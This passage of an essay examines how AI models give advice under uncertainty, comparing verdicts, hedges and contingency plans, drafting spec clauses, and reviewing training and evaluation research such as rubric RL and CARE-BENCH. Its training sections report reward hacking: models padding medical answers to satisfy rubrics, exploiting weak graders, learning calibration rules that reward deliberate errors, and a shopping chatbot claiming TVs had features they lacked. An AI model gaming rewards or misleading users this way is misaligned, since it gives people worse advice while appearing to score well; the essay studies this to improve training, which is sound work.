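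That answer has a default action and something like a trigger, so it's better than a hedge. But the user has just described dizziness that comes on suddenly and takes away their sight. Have they already met the trigger? They can't tell, and they don't know how soon to see the doctor or what to do if they faint. (Models also seem to find this part of the Spec hard to follow. *SpecEval* (2025) reports that GPT-4.1 averaged 79% across OpenAI's rules but scored lower on regulated advice.)

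Anthropic's constitution asks Claude to be calibrated, sounding neither more nor less sure than it should, and rejects "hedge-everything" help. Both requirements are sensible, but a model could meet them by telling the person with the bumped head that the injury is very probably minor, and stopping there.

### Scoring an answer only once

The October 2025 Spec also ranked the possible outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. This ranking works well for OpenAI's example of computing a hash, a string of characters that is either correct or not, but badly for advice that the person can revise later.

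Suppose we score the five results 2, 1, 0, −1 and −2, and apply those scores to the 1,000 people in the illness example, 20 of whom are seriously ill. The ranking has no category for a plan, so the table counts it as a hedged answer. The last column gives the average loss from the earlier calculations, assuming everyone follows through.

| Advice | Score for the 980 who are well | Score for the 20 who are ill | Average score | Average loss |
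|---|---|---|---|---|
| "You're fine" | 2 | −2 | 1.92 | 2.00 |
| "It's probably nothing, but it could be serious" | 1 | −1 | 0.96 | Depends on what they decide to do |
| "Stay at home, but go if the trigger appears" | 1 | −1 | 0.96 | 0.50 |

The verdict gets the best score even though it has the highest known loss. OpenAI asked for more caution when the stakes are high, so perhaps a confident wrong answer should score −100 here. The verdict's average would then fall to −0.04, below the other two. But the hedge and the plan would still tie, although 18 of the 20 ill people would see the plan's trigger and go to hospital. For those 18, the plan would rank below no answer.

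The scores are invented, but the tie doesn't depend on them. It arises because the ranking compares the answer with the truth at the moment the model gives it. A better test would measure what happens to someone who follows all of the advice, including the part that applies only if things go wrong.

### The October 2026 rewrite

OpenAI has since revised the Spec. In August 2026 it clarified how models should handle false premises and added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits", according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*. On 29 October it reorganised the document around five values. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that these include being truthful about the model's uncertainty and strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. OpenAI also dropped most of its detailed guidance on style.

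In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) found the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. The spec's emphasis on human agency suits contingency plans, because a person who knows what the advice depends on can change course without asking again.

### A draft

The following is an original proposal, not the text of any developer. It addresses the model as "you".

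> 1. Give a contingency plan when the user has to act before the answer is clear, a mistake would matter, and the user could notice the mistake in time to correct it.
> 2. Give a verdict when the stakes are small, or when nothing the user is likely to notice would change your advice. If waiting could cause serious, irreversible harm, or the user probably couldn't spot the signs or act on them, recommend the safer action now. If it is only a precaution, say so.
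> 3. Ask first when the user already knows something that could reverse the default action. Ask only the one or two questions most likely to reverse it. In a possible emergency, give the urgent instruction before the questions. If the user doesn't answer, put the exceptions in the first lines of the plan.
> 4. Open with the default action and how likely it is to be right. Give odds only if they come from data on similar cases. Then cover what the user should expect, what would change the advice, what to do in that case, and whom to contact. Give a date on which to act or stop checking if nothing has happened.
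> 5. Choose triggers that the user, or someone with them, can observe. Each must be evidence that the default action has become wrong, and must lead to one action.
> 6. Give no more than three triggers. Danger signs that call for the same action count as one. Never leave out a serious sign to save space.
> 7. If the user wants a short answer, keep the default action and the most serious trigger.
> 8. If you can check back later, offer to, and agree on a time. Write a plan that still works if you never check back. Don't assume that silence means all is well.

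The third clause differs from what OpenAI asked for in 2025. Its models were usually supposed to attempt an answer and mention what further information would help, unless the consequences of a wrong assumption would be too serious. That works for OpenAI's example, in which someone asks about colleges in Rochester and can easily point out that they meant the one in Minnesota. ChatGPT did roughly the same when it gave home-care advice to someone who was vomiting, then asked about medical conditions at the end. But a model can't easily tell that a wrong assumption would have serious consequences if nothing in the message sounds dangerous. It may be easier for the model to work out which answers from the user would reverse its advice.

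Clause 4 puts the default action first because people stop reading before the end. The evidence on wording supports the observable triggers in clause 5, but the limit of three in clause 6 is a guess. The plan for the bumped head just fits that limit, with one list of signs for ringing 999, one for going to A&E and one for ringing 111.

The requirement that a trigger be evidence is meant to exclude things that are easy to measure but irrelevant. In another of OpenAI's examples, a user asks whether to buy shares in a company called Acme. The plan "Buy, but sell if the price falls 20%" fails the requirement because a fall in the price doesn't show that the shares will keep falling. By then the user has also already lost the money. A verdict is better here, and OpenAI's approved answer comes close to one by pointing out that most people do better with funds that track the whole market than with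 individual shares.

OpenAI would have to change more than one part of the Spec to adopt this draft. The Spec gives each section a level of authority, and higher levels override lower ones. In the 2025 version, the section on expressing uncertainty was a "guideline", the lowest level, which context alone can override. The section on regulated advice was at the higher "developer" level, which companies that build products on the model can override but users can't. If OpenAI added the draft as a guideline, "stay at home tonight" might count as definitive medical advice, in which case the section on regulated advice would override the draft.

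The simplest remedy would be to add a sentence to the higher rule, allowing the assistant to recommend a default action with triggers for changing it. A company might have legal reasons to switch off this permission, since many countries require a licence to give some kinds of advice. Its assistant could still tell users what to do until they see a professional, such as "See your GP this week, but ring 999 if you faint and don't come round quickly."

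### Should I fix my mortgage now?

Suppose it is early December and a British homeowner's fixed-rate mortgage deal ends on 28 February. They ask an assistant whether to lock in a new rate now or wait in case rates fall.

The assistant should first ask whether they expect to move house or pay off a large part of the loan soon. Lenders often charge people who leave a fixed deal early, so a "yes" could reverse the advice. If the homeowner says no, an answer that complies with the draft might be:

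> I'd reserve a new fixed rate with your lender this week. I can't predict whether rates will fall by the end of February, but this protects you if they rise. Before accepting, I'd ask the lender to confirm that you can switch to a cheaper deal without a fee until the new one starts. If it won't, I'd ask a mortgage broker to find one that will. I'd check your lender's rates on 1 January, 1 February and 14 February, and ask to switch that day if the same kind of deal has become cheaper, including fees. I'd also ring the lender before the new deal starts if you decide to move house, and on 14 February if you don't have written confirmation of your new rate by then, because otherwise you'll probably go onto their standard variable rate, which is usually much higher.

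This plan has a default action, three triggers and a time limit, and it doesn't require predicting interest rates. Suppose the homeowner owes £200,000 and rates are equally likely to rise or fall by half a percentage point by February. Waiting would then save or cost them about £1,000 a year, so on average it saves nothing, and neither does locking in without the right to switch. With a free switch, they save about £1,000 a year if rates fall and lose nothing if rates rise, so reserving now is worth about £500 a year more on average than either alternative.

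An answer that fails might be:

> Whether to lock in now depends on your circumstances and where interest rates go. You may want to wait if you think rates will fall, but locking in could give you peace of mind if you think they'll rise. You could also watch the market and consider speaking to a qualified mortgage adviser.

It looks like conditional advice because it contains two "ifs", but it depends on which way the homeowner thinks rates will go, and they asked because they don't know. "Keep an eye on the market" has no date, threshold or action. If the homeowner does nothing until March, they will probably be paying the variable rate.

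### If the assistant can check back

So far the homeowner has to remember 14 February, but some assistants could remember it for them. On 30 October 2026, OpenAI gave developers an experimental option to give an agent the current time periodically. Three days later, it made outbound phone calls through its voice model available to all organisations. A developer could combine the two so that an assistant calls the homeowner on 14 February.

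An assistant can also watch for a trigger itself, so that nobody has to remember to check for it. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) describes a small contingency plan, given as an example in OpenAI's new Model Spec, in which an agent pays bills automatically but asks the user first if the bank details on a bill have changed.

In a less convincing example from the 2025 version, the user leaves a pan and steps out of view during a video call. OpenAI wanted the assistant to say nothing until black smoke appeared, and counted an earlier warning as premature. Frequent warnings are annoying, but by the time there is smoke, the user may be out of earshot or the call may have dropped. The draft therefore requires a plan that works without the check.

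The other difficulty is that silence is ambiguous. Someone with a head injury who doesn't answer a message at midnight may be asleep or unconscious. The assistant can't tell which, so it should agree with them in advance on what to do, for instance by asking whether it may ring a flatmate.

A check-in can also reveal private information. According to KIberblick, the new Spec includes a case in which a woman has told the model she is pregnant, and the model mustn't reveal this when drafting a message to her colleagues. Similarly, "Have you been sick since you hit your head?" shouldn't appear in a work chat. The new Spec also warns that remembered information may be out of date, so the assistant should ask how the person is before repeating yesterday's advice.

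### Does a plan make the user responsible?

A contingency plan leaves a record that protects the developer. If someone dies at home from a brain bleed, the developer can point to a chat log in which the assistant told them to go to hospital if they became confused. The death then looks like their fault, even though the confusion itself might have stopped them from going. Critics could reasonably say that the assistant has given a frightened amateur a professional's job.

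The user already has most of that responsibility, though. Someone told "you're fine, stay at home" still has to decide what to do if they vomit at two in the morning. A contingency plan gives them more information for that decision and adds hardly any responsibility.

The objection is stronger when the alternative is "go now". By offering a plan instead, the developer chooses to rely on the user, which makes people worse off on average if too few of them follow the plan. If a developer can predict that many people will ignore or misunderstand a plan, it can't blame them when they do. The second clause of the draft therefore has the adviser recommend the safer option to people who probably couldn't spot the signs or act on them. Someone who is drunk and alone after a head injury should go to hospital, even if the list of signs is clear.

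OpenAI warns, in a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, that a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" risks paternalism. A developer who tried to avoid the problem by having the model make more decisions itself would also run this risk. A plan at least lets the user see the reasoning and go to A&E anyway.

### Will it turn into boilerplate?

The draft seems most likely to fail because models rewarded for including triggers could learn to end every answer with "if things get worse, seek advice". Nearly all of the medical answers that Reis tested already mentioned seeing a professional, and GPs often fall back on generic advice when ending an appointment.

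A rule that required a contingency plan in every reply would undo some of OpenAI's efforts to cut unnecessary text. The company's *Model Release Notes* describe a March 2026 update to GPT-5.3 Instant that cut unnecessary caveats, and a May update to GPT-5.5 Instant that made overly long or bullet-heavy replies less common.

Reading a plan also takes time, which is why the second clause asks for a plain verdict when the stakes are small.

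A simple test would catch much of the rest. If a trigger would make just as much sense under a completely different question, the model should delete it or make it more specific. For example, "Seek advice if your situation changes" could go under a question about mortgages, headaches or cracks in the wall, while "Ring the lender if you don't have written confirmation by 14 February" fits only the mortgage question. The test isn't perfect, because some good triggers, such as difficulty breathing, apply to many problems, but those are usually specific enough to act on.

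### Rules or judgement?

Perhaps a good model, like a good doctor, shouldn't work from eight numbered clauses. Anthropic's constitution warns that a model trained always to recommend professional help, even when that doesn't serve the person, may learn that it is the sort of adviser that puts protecting itself first, and behave that way elsewhere. A rule to always include triggers could have the same effect. How often models generalise this way is an open question about training, but the possibility is a good reason to explain the purpose of each rule and to allow exceptions.

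In its 2025 Spec, OpenAI conceded that a model could in theory work out some defaults from general principles. It argued for writing them down mainly because working them out on the fly is impractical and makes the model's behaviour harder to predict. Predictability matters for advice about emergencies, where two people with the same symptoms shouldn't get opposite instructions because one phrased the question differently.

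The two companies' approaches overlap more than this suggests. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI expects models to use the general aims in the preamble when it is unclear how a rule applies. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* asks for good judgement in situations the instructions don't cover. Mowshowitz still sees a contrast between OpenAI's rules of action and Anthropic's emphasis on character, and thinks the latest revision may have widened it.

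Rules seem best suited to the form of a contingency plan. For example, a rule could tell the model to put the default action first, which rarely does harm and is easy to check. Whether someone needs a plan, and what the default should be, depends on too many details to settle in advance. A specification can teach this judgement through examples, but the examples have to be hard. Mowshowitz complains that many of OpenAI's new examples have such obvious answers that they don't help a model with difficult cases.

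A useful example for this draft would be someone with health anxiety who has asked five times tonight whether a headache is a brain tumour. They already have a plan from the first answer, and nothing has changed since. The draft's first clause, read literally, calls for another plan, but a new list of symptoms would give them more to check for. The assistant should ask whether anything is different. If not, it should remind them of the date they agreed on for seeing the GP, and add no new triggers.

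## How could a model be trained to do it?

A specification has no effect until developers train a model to follow it. They can do this in three main ways, each of which can push the model towards verdicts or hedges even when the developers want contingency plans.

### Examples, preferences and rubrics

The simplest method is fine-tuning on examples. The developer collects questions with good answers and adjusts the model to make similar answers more likely. The model copies whatever the examples have in common. If most of them are verdicts, it will mostly give verdicts. If they all end with a list of warning signs, it may add one where none is needed, such as in an answer about cooking rice.

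Preference training uses comparisons instead. People choose the better of two answers, and the developer trains a second model, called a reward model, to predict their choices. The assistant then writes many answers and is trained to produce more like those the reward model scores highly. This process penalizes hedging. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found that human raters were biased against answers that expressed doubt. A reward model gave plain statements an average score of 4.03, compared with 0.82 for statements with added certainty and less for hedged ones. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) found that reward models also rated the same answer higher when it came with a higher confidence score, whether or not the answer was good.

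Both studies are old for this field, and neither tested contingency plans, which raters might like better than hedges. But raters usually choose before anyone knows the outcome, so someone comparing two answers about a bumped head would see no drawback to "you're fine."

The third method is reinforcement learning with rubric scores. A rubric is a list of checkable criteria for an answer, such as "gives a date for seeing the GP". A grader, usually another language model, decides which criteria an answer meets, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The method looks well suited to contingency plans because most of their parts are easy to check. However, a model can also score well by including everything the rubric might mention.

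Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, found that 90.2% of the weight in a sample of rubrics rewarded an answer for containing something. Only 8.6% depended on its being correct or leaving something out. They then compared a model's medical answers before and after training. Judges who had the rubric preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions, but judges without it preferred the untrained one on 78.4%. (The judges were leading AI models, not doctors.)

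*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports a similar result for a small model, Qwen3-4B. Rubric training raised its coverage of the criteria from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score fell from 54.1 to 26.0 on separate criteria that doctors had written to test whether an answer suits the person asking. The trained model answered the message "My baby has a fever" with 10,900 characters and failed both of the doctors' criteria for that message, one of which was not to bury the referral in text. In another answer, the advice to call 911 first appeared after 2,165 characters.

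### ClinAlign

In *ClinAlign*, Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2026) come closest to training a model to give contingency plans, though they don't use the term. They started with 7,034 medical questions that people had asked chatbots, each with two answers, and three doctors independently chose the better answer. All three agreed on 55.2% of the questions, so two doctors agreed about 70% of the time on average. The doctors agreed with the users' choices only 60–64% of the time. Training on users' choices would therefore teach a model something different from what doctors want, though the doctors often disagreed with each other too.

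GPT-5.1 then drafted a rubric for each question, one doctor corrected it and a second checked the result. About three-quarters of the rubrics passed the first time. The work took 111 doctors a total of 632 hours and cost \$15,173, or just over \$2 a question. That is cheap, but the doctors spent only about five minutes per question, which isn't long for three votes and at least two reviews.

Lyu and colleagues condensed the rubrics into 119 reusable principles to cover more questions without taking more of doctors' time. They sorted these by urgency, uncertainty, the user's expertise and the type of task. One urgency category, "conditionally emergent", is for questions where the user hasn't given enough information to rule out an urgent danger. It includes the bumped head and the message about vomiting from someone who might have diabetes.

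Under one principle for these cases, the model should explain calmly that the problem could be serious and then give the next steps in order: stop any unsafe exposure, avoid doing further harm and monitor symptoms. It should also say when and where to seek care. The category's definition adds targeted questions and clear warning signs. Another category, for advice on looking after yourself at home, includes measurable targets and time windows for following up. Together these cover most of a contingency plan. For each new question, GPT-5.1 decides which categories it belongs to and turns the matching principles into a rubric.

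Before using rubrics as rewards, Lyu and colleagues tried fine-tuning a small model on example answers, which failed. They took 3,000 questions from HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations with rubrics written by doctors. They gave GPT-5.1 each question with its rubric and had it write three answers. After fine-tuning on these answers, the small model's score on the same questions rose from 41.3% to about 52%, but its score on 2,000 new questions showed no lasting improvement. They concluded that the model had memorised the rubrics.

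This may be due more to those answers than to fine-tuning itself. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* reports that fine-tuning a similar model on a different set of answers raised its HealthBench score from 26.1 to 35.1 and left it scoring higher than before on the doctors' separate criteria.

Rubric training worked much better for Lyu and colleagues. The table shows results for the same small model, and the last column is from a different medical test.

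| Rubrics used in training | HealthBench, hard questions | HealthBench, all questions | Safety and ethics |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.2 | 40.6 | 66.1 |
| Drafted by GPT-5.1 | 21.2 | 46.9 | 85.3 |
| Drafted by GPT-5.1, corrected by doctors | 22.9 | 51.0 | 81.7 |
| Generated from the principles | 24.4 | 51.1 | 80.7 |
| Generated from the principles, with 16,872 extra questions | 27.2 | 52.9 | 87.2 |

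Most of the gain on hard questions came from the uncorrected draft rubrics. The doctors' corrections added 1.7 points on hard questions and 4.1 points overall, though the safety score was slightly lower with them. The principles did about as well as the corrected rubrics, which is encouraging for training on questions that no doctor has seen.

None of these scores measures contingency plans specifically. HealthBench also rewards coverage, so a model can score higher while giving worse advice, as Qwen3-4B did. The trained model improved on a general test without medical rubrics too, which makes this less likely in its case. But the training still rewards an answer for containing warning signs, without measuring whether anyone would act on them.

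### Paying for honest probabilities

Several groups have tried to make models more honest about how sure they are. This honesty would improve a plan's opening judgement, but not the rest of the plan.

In *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025) trained models to hedge according to how consistent their answers were. They asked a model the same factual question ten times and checked how many of the other answers contradicted each one. They added "likely" to an answer if about 60% of the others were compatible with it, and "certain" if more than 90% were. Then they fine-tuned the model on the hedged answers. On a scale where 0.5 means the hedges are unrelated to the model's consistency and 1 means they match it perfectly, one model's score rose from 0.52 to 0.78, while its accuracy hardly changed.

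A faithful hedge can still be useless. When asked who directed *Two of Us*, the trained model answered, "It is unlikely that Bryan Elsley was the director of Two of Us." In one test, more than half of its answers contained "impossible" or "almost impossible". Eikema and colleagues acknowledge that a model that gives the same wrong answer every time will also present it as certain. They tested only short factual questions, where nothing changes after the model answers.

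Reinforcement learning can correct overconfidence if the developer knows the right answers. Training usually pays 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a lucky guess earns as much as knowledge. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, subtract a penalty for misplaced confidence. With $C$ again for stated confidence and $Z$ for correctness (1 or 0), the reward is

$$R = Z - (C - Z)^2$$

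If the answer has a probability $p$ of being right, the average reward works out as

$$p^2 - (C - p)^2$$

The first term is largest when the model picks the answer most likely to be right, and the second is zero only when the model states its true chance of being right. Statisticians use the term "proper scoring rule" for a rule that rewards honest probabilities most.

A model trained this way had an average calibration error of 0.03 on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, compared with 0.37 for a model trained only to be right. The two were about equally accurate. On unfamiliar kinds of questions, the errors were 0.21 and 0.46, so even the better-calibrated model's confidence was off by about 21 percentage points on average.

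*On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) shows that some rules reward a model for being wrong on purpose. Suppose the reward is $1 + \ln C$ for a right answer and $\ln(1-C)$ for a wrong one, where $C$ is the model's stated confidence. An honest 50% guess then scores an average of −0.19, while a deliberately wrong answer with almost no confidence scores nearly 0. Tan and colleagues found that models learned to exploit such rules in training. They also describe rules that are safe from this exploit and lean towards overconfidence or underconfidence. A developer who worries more about false reassurance than needless alarm might choose one that leans towards underconfidence.

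### Acting on the probability

A model can also state a sensible probability and then decide without using it. *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues, 2026) tested this with six small models. In one case, a model estimated how likely a student was to drop out of university. In a new conversation, it was told that the penalty would be 100 for offering the student unnecessary support and 1,000 for failing to prevent a dropout. It then had to restate the probability and decide whether to offer support. By the break-even formula from the illness example, it should offer support whenever the chance of dropping out is above about 9%.

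When the models answered without writing out their reasoning, between a quarter and a half of their decisions contradicted the probability in the same reply. Their probabilities also shifted once the costs appeared, even though the evidence about the student hadn't changed.

Yamin and colleagues fine-tuned the models on examples that kept each model's original estimate and added the decision that followed from it. After this training, three of the larger models contradicted themselves in fewer than 2% of decisions when they wrote out their reasoning and the decisions were presented in a familiar way. The skill carried over well to new subjects but less well to new ways of describing the costs. Without written reasoning, the trained models still chose wrongly in 16–43% of cases when the costs were described in an unfamiliar way.

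They also trained the models to decline to decide when a prompt left out one of the costs, and the best model learned to do this almost perfectly. This could be a bad habit in an adviser, though. Hardly anyone who asks about a bumped head says how much they would mind a wasted evening in A&E, and an assistant that gave no recommendation until they did would be hedging. It would do better to assume ordinary costs and let the person object.

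The models could only act or hold off. A contingency plan adds the option of holding off for now and acting if something changes. This training would not teach a model which changes to watch for.

### A proposal: simulate what happens next

These methods mostly reward a model for what it writes. A developer could instead reward the model based on what happens to someone who receives its advice. The proposal below is untested, although parts of it already exist.

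The nearest precedent is *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), which trained chatbots to help customers choose products. One version was trained on simulated customers' immediate judgements of its advice, and the other on judgements they made after finding out whether the product met their needs. When 200 people tried the chatbots, they at first rated the two versions about equally, at 3.74 and 3.69 out of 5. Once they learned what they had bought, they rated the version trained on immediate judgements 2.65 and regretted 64% of their decisions, compared with 3.71 and 23% for the other version. A chatbot trained on immediate judgements had learned, for example, to tell customers that televisions had a feature they lacked.

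The same idea could work for contingency plans:

Developers could start with a message such as "I hit my head an hour ago and feel fine" and draw a hidden condition that fits it, with each condition as common as it is among real people who would send that message. They would then write out what the person will experience, hour by hour, without treatment. The model never sees the condition, but it can ask questions, with a small penalty for each, before it gives its advice. A simulated user then reads the advice and lives through the next two weeks. The user skims, forgets things, misses some symptoms and sometimes stays at home when the advice was to go to hospital. The developers add up penalties for trips, delays, untreated illness and the length of the advice. They repeat this with many hidden conditions, average the results, and train the model to make the advice with the lowest average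 penalty more likely.

With the numbers from the illness example, and before any penalty for length, "you're fine" would score −2, "go now" −1 and a plan that everyone follows −0.50. The model would get no reward for including a trigger unless the trigger got ill people to hospital in time. If only half of the simulated users followed through, the plan would score about −1.25, worse than "go now", so the model could also learn when not to offer a plan.

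The averaging in the last step is essential. Training methods often compare a group of answers and rescale their scores by the spread within the group. Suppose the simulator tests each of eight answers on one simulated person, and seven of them score 0. If the eighth scores −100 because the person dies at home, rescaling makes that count exactly as much as −1 for a needless trip. If 2% of people are seriously ill, about 85% of such groups won't include a single ill person, so "you're fine" will usually look best. The simulator should therefore test each answer on plenty of serious cases, then weight those cases by their true frequency when averaging.

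In *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents*, Murphy and Saenz (2026) built simple simulations with hidden conditions and a penalty for each question. When they rewarded a small medical model only for the outcome, its average score often rose while it failed in rare, dangerous cases. In one case of abdominal pain, the best strategy was to gather four findings before starting emergency treatment, but the model committed to a decision after one. Adding a reward for questions that reduced uncertainty helped, but too large a reward made the model ask too many questions. The diagnostic test had only two high-risk cases, so the results for dangerous illnesses are uncertain.

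Murphy and Saenz also found that reinforcement learning didn't reliably fix gaps in the examples a model started from. So a developer should probably fine-tune the model on a varied set of good plans, including plans for rare emergencies, before training it on simulated outcomes.

Much more realistic simulated patients already exist. In *ResidencyRL*, Liévin, Schmidgall and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained a version of Gemini on 57,000 simulated cases, some with patients who withheld information. One woman with swollen lips mentions "a blood pressure pill" but names it only if the model asks. After training, the model missed 31% fewer warning signs with difficult patients. But the simulation stops when the consultation ends, and a grader scores the model against a rubric. The proposal would keep these simulated patients but continue the simulation after they go home.

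### What could go wrong?

A model might learn to put too many triggers in its answers. Suppose a wasted trip to hospital takes four hours and people read 240 words a minute. Reading another 240 words would then take one minute, or 1/240 of a trip. In the illness example, getting to hospital late instead of never saves the equivalent of 89 wasted trips, so the extra words would be worthwhile if they did that for one reader in 21,000. A penalty based on reading time would therefore do little to prevent the model from adding triggers.

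A bigger penalty for length may not help much either. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* found that making the answers 42% shorter did not change their score on the doctors' criteria. The main drawback of a long plan is that people miss the important part, so the simulated user should miss it too, perhaps by reading from the top and stopping at a random point. The simulated user would then often miss advice to call 911 that came after 2,165 characters, and the model would score lower for putting it there.

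Developers who prefer rubrics can reduce the problem by grouping the criteria. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* proposes scoring each group as $q_1 q_2 \cdots q_n$, where each $q$ is 1 if the answer meets that criterion and 0 if it doesn't, so a group with one missing part earns nothing. A group also loses its credit if the answer commits a specified failure, such as delaying urgent care. This method raised the score on the doctors' criteria from 26.0 to 36.8, still well below the untrained model's 54.1. In a rubric for contingency plans, a trigger should earn credit only if it comes with an action and a contact.

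Simulated users may be too good at following advice. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared them with real customers and found them too polite, too wordy and too informative. When GPT-4o played the customer, 1.0% of its messages were short, compared with 15.3% of real people's. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) tested 24 simulators on coding and writing tasks and also found a large gap between simulated and real users. Combining simulators with different strengths was a first step towards closing it. The problem is widespread, because developers who train assistants on simulated users usually use language models to play them, according to *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026).

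Training on contingency plans could fail if a language model plays the user. The model will interpret "come back if you get worse" correctly and recall all twelve warning signs, so the training wouldn't teach the assistant to be more specific. It would be safer to base the simulated user's rates of forgetting and ignoring advice on studies of real patients, such as the one from the emergency department in Delft. The simulator should also describe events as the user would experience them ("slept from two until four in the afternoon") instead of naming the symptom.

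The simulated illnesses may also be unrealistic. Almond and colleagues found that research on how illnesses develop over time is scarce, so the timing of symptoms in the simulator would often be a guess, which the model would learn as fact. Varying the time course between simulations would at least teach the model not to depend on symptoms appearing at a precise hour.

The proposal needs less grading than a rubric does, but a grader still has to decide whether that two-hour nap counts as the "unusual drowsiness" in the advice. If the grader is a language model, the assistant can learn to exploit its mistakes. Mahmoud and colleagues trained a model on medical questions with a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini. Early in training, three stronger models unanimously rejected 39% of the criteria that the grader had newly marked as met, and by the end they rejected 65%. With a stronger grader, the figure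 stayed between 15% and 21%. A common mistake was to give full credit when an answer met only part of a criterion. In a contingency plan, that could mean giving full credit for a trigger with no action attached. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes catching the problem early by having a stronger model from a different developer re-mark a sample of answers every 20 training steps.

Finally, the model may learn a habit that is too narrow. If every training case is medical, it might tell someone with a late invoice to seek urgent help, or learn the self-protective outlook that Anthropic's constitution warns about. Evidence is mixed on how well such training carries over to new situations. A model that Liang and colleagues trained only on shopping also made fewer things up on other subjects, but the models that Yamin and colleagues trained struggled with unfamiliar descriptions of the same decision.

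Varied training cases seem to help. With a fixed amount of computing, Lyu and colleagues got better results from training on more questions than from repeating the same ones. The training cases should therefore include cracked walls, unpaid debts, and trivial choices for which a one-line verdict is best. Some cases would be easier to simulate than an illness. For example, past interest rates are public, so a simulator could replay them to test advice about when to fix a mortgage.

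## How could it be measured?

Developers can't judge a model's contingency plans by counting the warning signs they list, because a model can learn to add warning signs to every answer. The most relevant test so far, from August 2026, measures only whether a reply tells the patient the right thing to do now.

### Cases that unfold in stages

*CARE-BENCH* (Hua, Na and Ayubcha, 2026) contains 500 cases rebuilt from published consultations and patients' questions to doctors, so that each patient reveals the facts in up to three stages. GPT-5.5 drafted the stages, and a public health student and a medical trainee checked the doubtful ones. At each stage, the model should take one of four actions: ask for missing information, recommend self-care or monitoring, recommend a non-urgent appointment, or send the patient for urgent care. If a patient says only "I feel dizzy", the model should ask for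 more information. If the patient then mentions weakness on one side, it should send them for emergency care.

The researchers tested 11 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on 269 stages from 123 cases. Each model wrote ordinary replies of up to about 225 words, first without instructions and then with a short instruction to be brief, be safe and give the next action. GPT-5.5 then classified every reply as one of the four actions.

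The main score, macro-F1, starts from two figures for each action. Precision is how often the action was right when the model chose it, and recall is how often the model chose it when it was right. They combine as

$$F_1 = 2 \times \frac{\text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Macro-F1 is the plain average of the four results, so a rare action counts as much as a common one. A perfect model would score 100, and one that always recommended a non-urgent appointment would score about 13. The 11 models scored between 31 and 50 without the instruction and between 47 and 63 with it.

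The next table gives average recall across the models.

| Right action | Chosen without the instruction | Chosen with it |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for missing information | 19.0% | 33.5% |
| Self-care or monitoring | 54.7% | 45.3% |
| Non-urgent appointment | 47.8% | 73.4% |
| Urgent care | 72.9% | 75.8% |

The models were much better at identifying emergencies than at identifying cases where they had too little information. When they should have asked for more, their most common mistake was to recommend a non-urgent appointment.

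The instruction helped most models, but it also made them more likely to send people to a professional. With it, GPT-5.5 missed only 10% of urgent cases but recommended professional care in 57% of the cases that didn't yet need it. Gemini Pro made that recommendation in only 15% of such cases but missed 64% of the people who needed a professional.

Revealing the facts of a case in stages exposes mistakes that giving them all at once would miss. On the public half of the test, the models given the instruction were right 58% of the time overall and 74% of the time at the final stage, when they had all the facts. They got every stage right in only 35% of cases.

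### How the scoring treats an "if"

The scoring rules penalize contingency plans less than the rules in the retest of ChatGPT Health's cases, where graders marked many sensible plans as undertriage. Hua and colleagues told GPT-5.5 to code the strongest action that the reply recommends now, and not to count urgent care that depends on a future trigger. "Stay at home, but go to A&E if you vomit" therefore counts as self-care, which is correct if the person should be at home. The plan to test for ketones and see a doctor that day would count as urgent care, because that label includes same-day care.

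A reply that recommends care and also asks a question counts only as recommending care. The 33.5% of answers scored as "ask" are therefore those that asked a question and held back their advice, and some of the other 66.5% may also have contained a good question. The rule is defensible because a person who has already been told to book an appointment may not bother to answer. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late*, the study of replies to vague messages, used more lenient scoring and didn't treat advice before questions as automatically unsafe.

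GPT-5.5's sorting was fairly reliable. Two people checked 120 replies. One agreed with GPT-5.5 on 95% of them and the other on 85%, and they agreed with each other on 90%. The length limit is a bigger worry because it may have cut off the crucial advice in up to 9% of replies, though a patient might well have stopped reading by then too.

### "I feel dizzy. What should I do?"

Hua and colleagues asked ChatGPT-5.5 this question in May 2026. The reply began with advice to sit or lie down, avoid driving and stairs, and sip water, followed by instructions to call 911 if the dizziness was "new/severe" or came with any of about a dozen other signs. It then listed common causes, from skipped meals to anxiety, and ended with several questions, including whether the user could walk steadily.

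All of this is relevant, but Hua and colleagues argue that a dizzy person would struggle to find the next step in the reply. They think it should have asked for the missing facts and included a brief safety precaution. This is the strongest criticism of contingency plans, because the reply contains most of what a plan should have: something to do now, triggers and a number to ring. Adding a time limit and an expected course could make the reply worse.

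Requiring a plan to open with one default action isn't quite enough, because this reply does that and still leaves the user to work out whether to call for help. "Sit or lie down" is good advice whatever the cause, but it covers only the next few minutes. The first trigger makes the decision to call harder. Someone who types "I feel dizzy" probably means that it has just started, so their dizziness is "new" and, read literally, the trigger means they should already be calling 911.

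The bumped-head plan has a milder form of the same fault, with six conditions before the advice to stay at home. An assistant can avoid this by asking first and saving the plan for its next message. A better first reply to the dizzy user might be:

> Sit or lie down now. If you have chest pain, trouble speaking, or weakness on one side, call 911. If not, when did this start, and have you fainted or hit your head?

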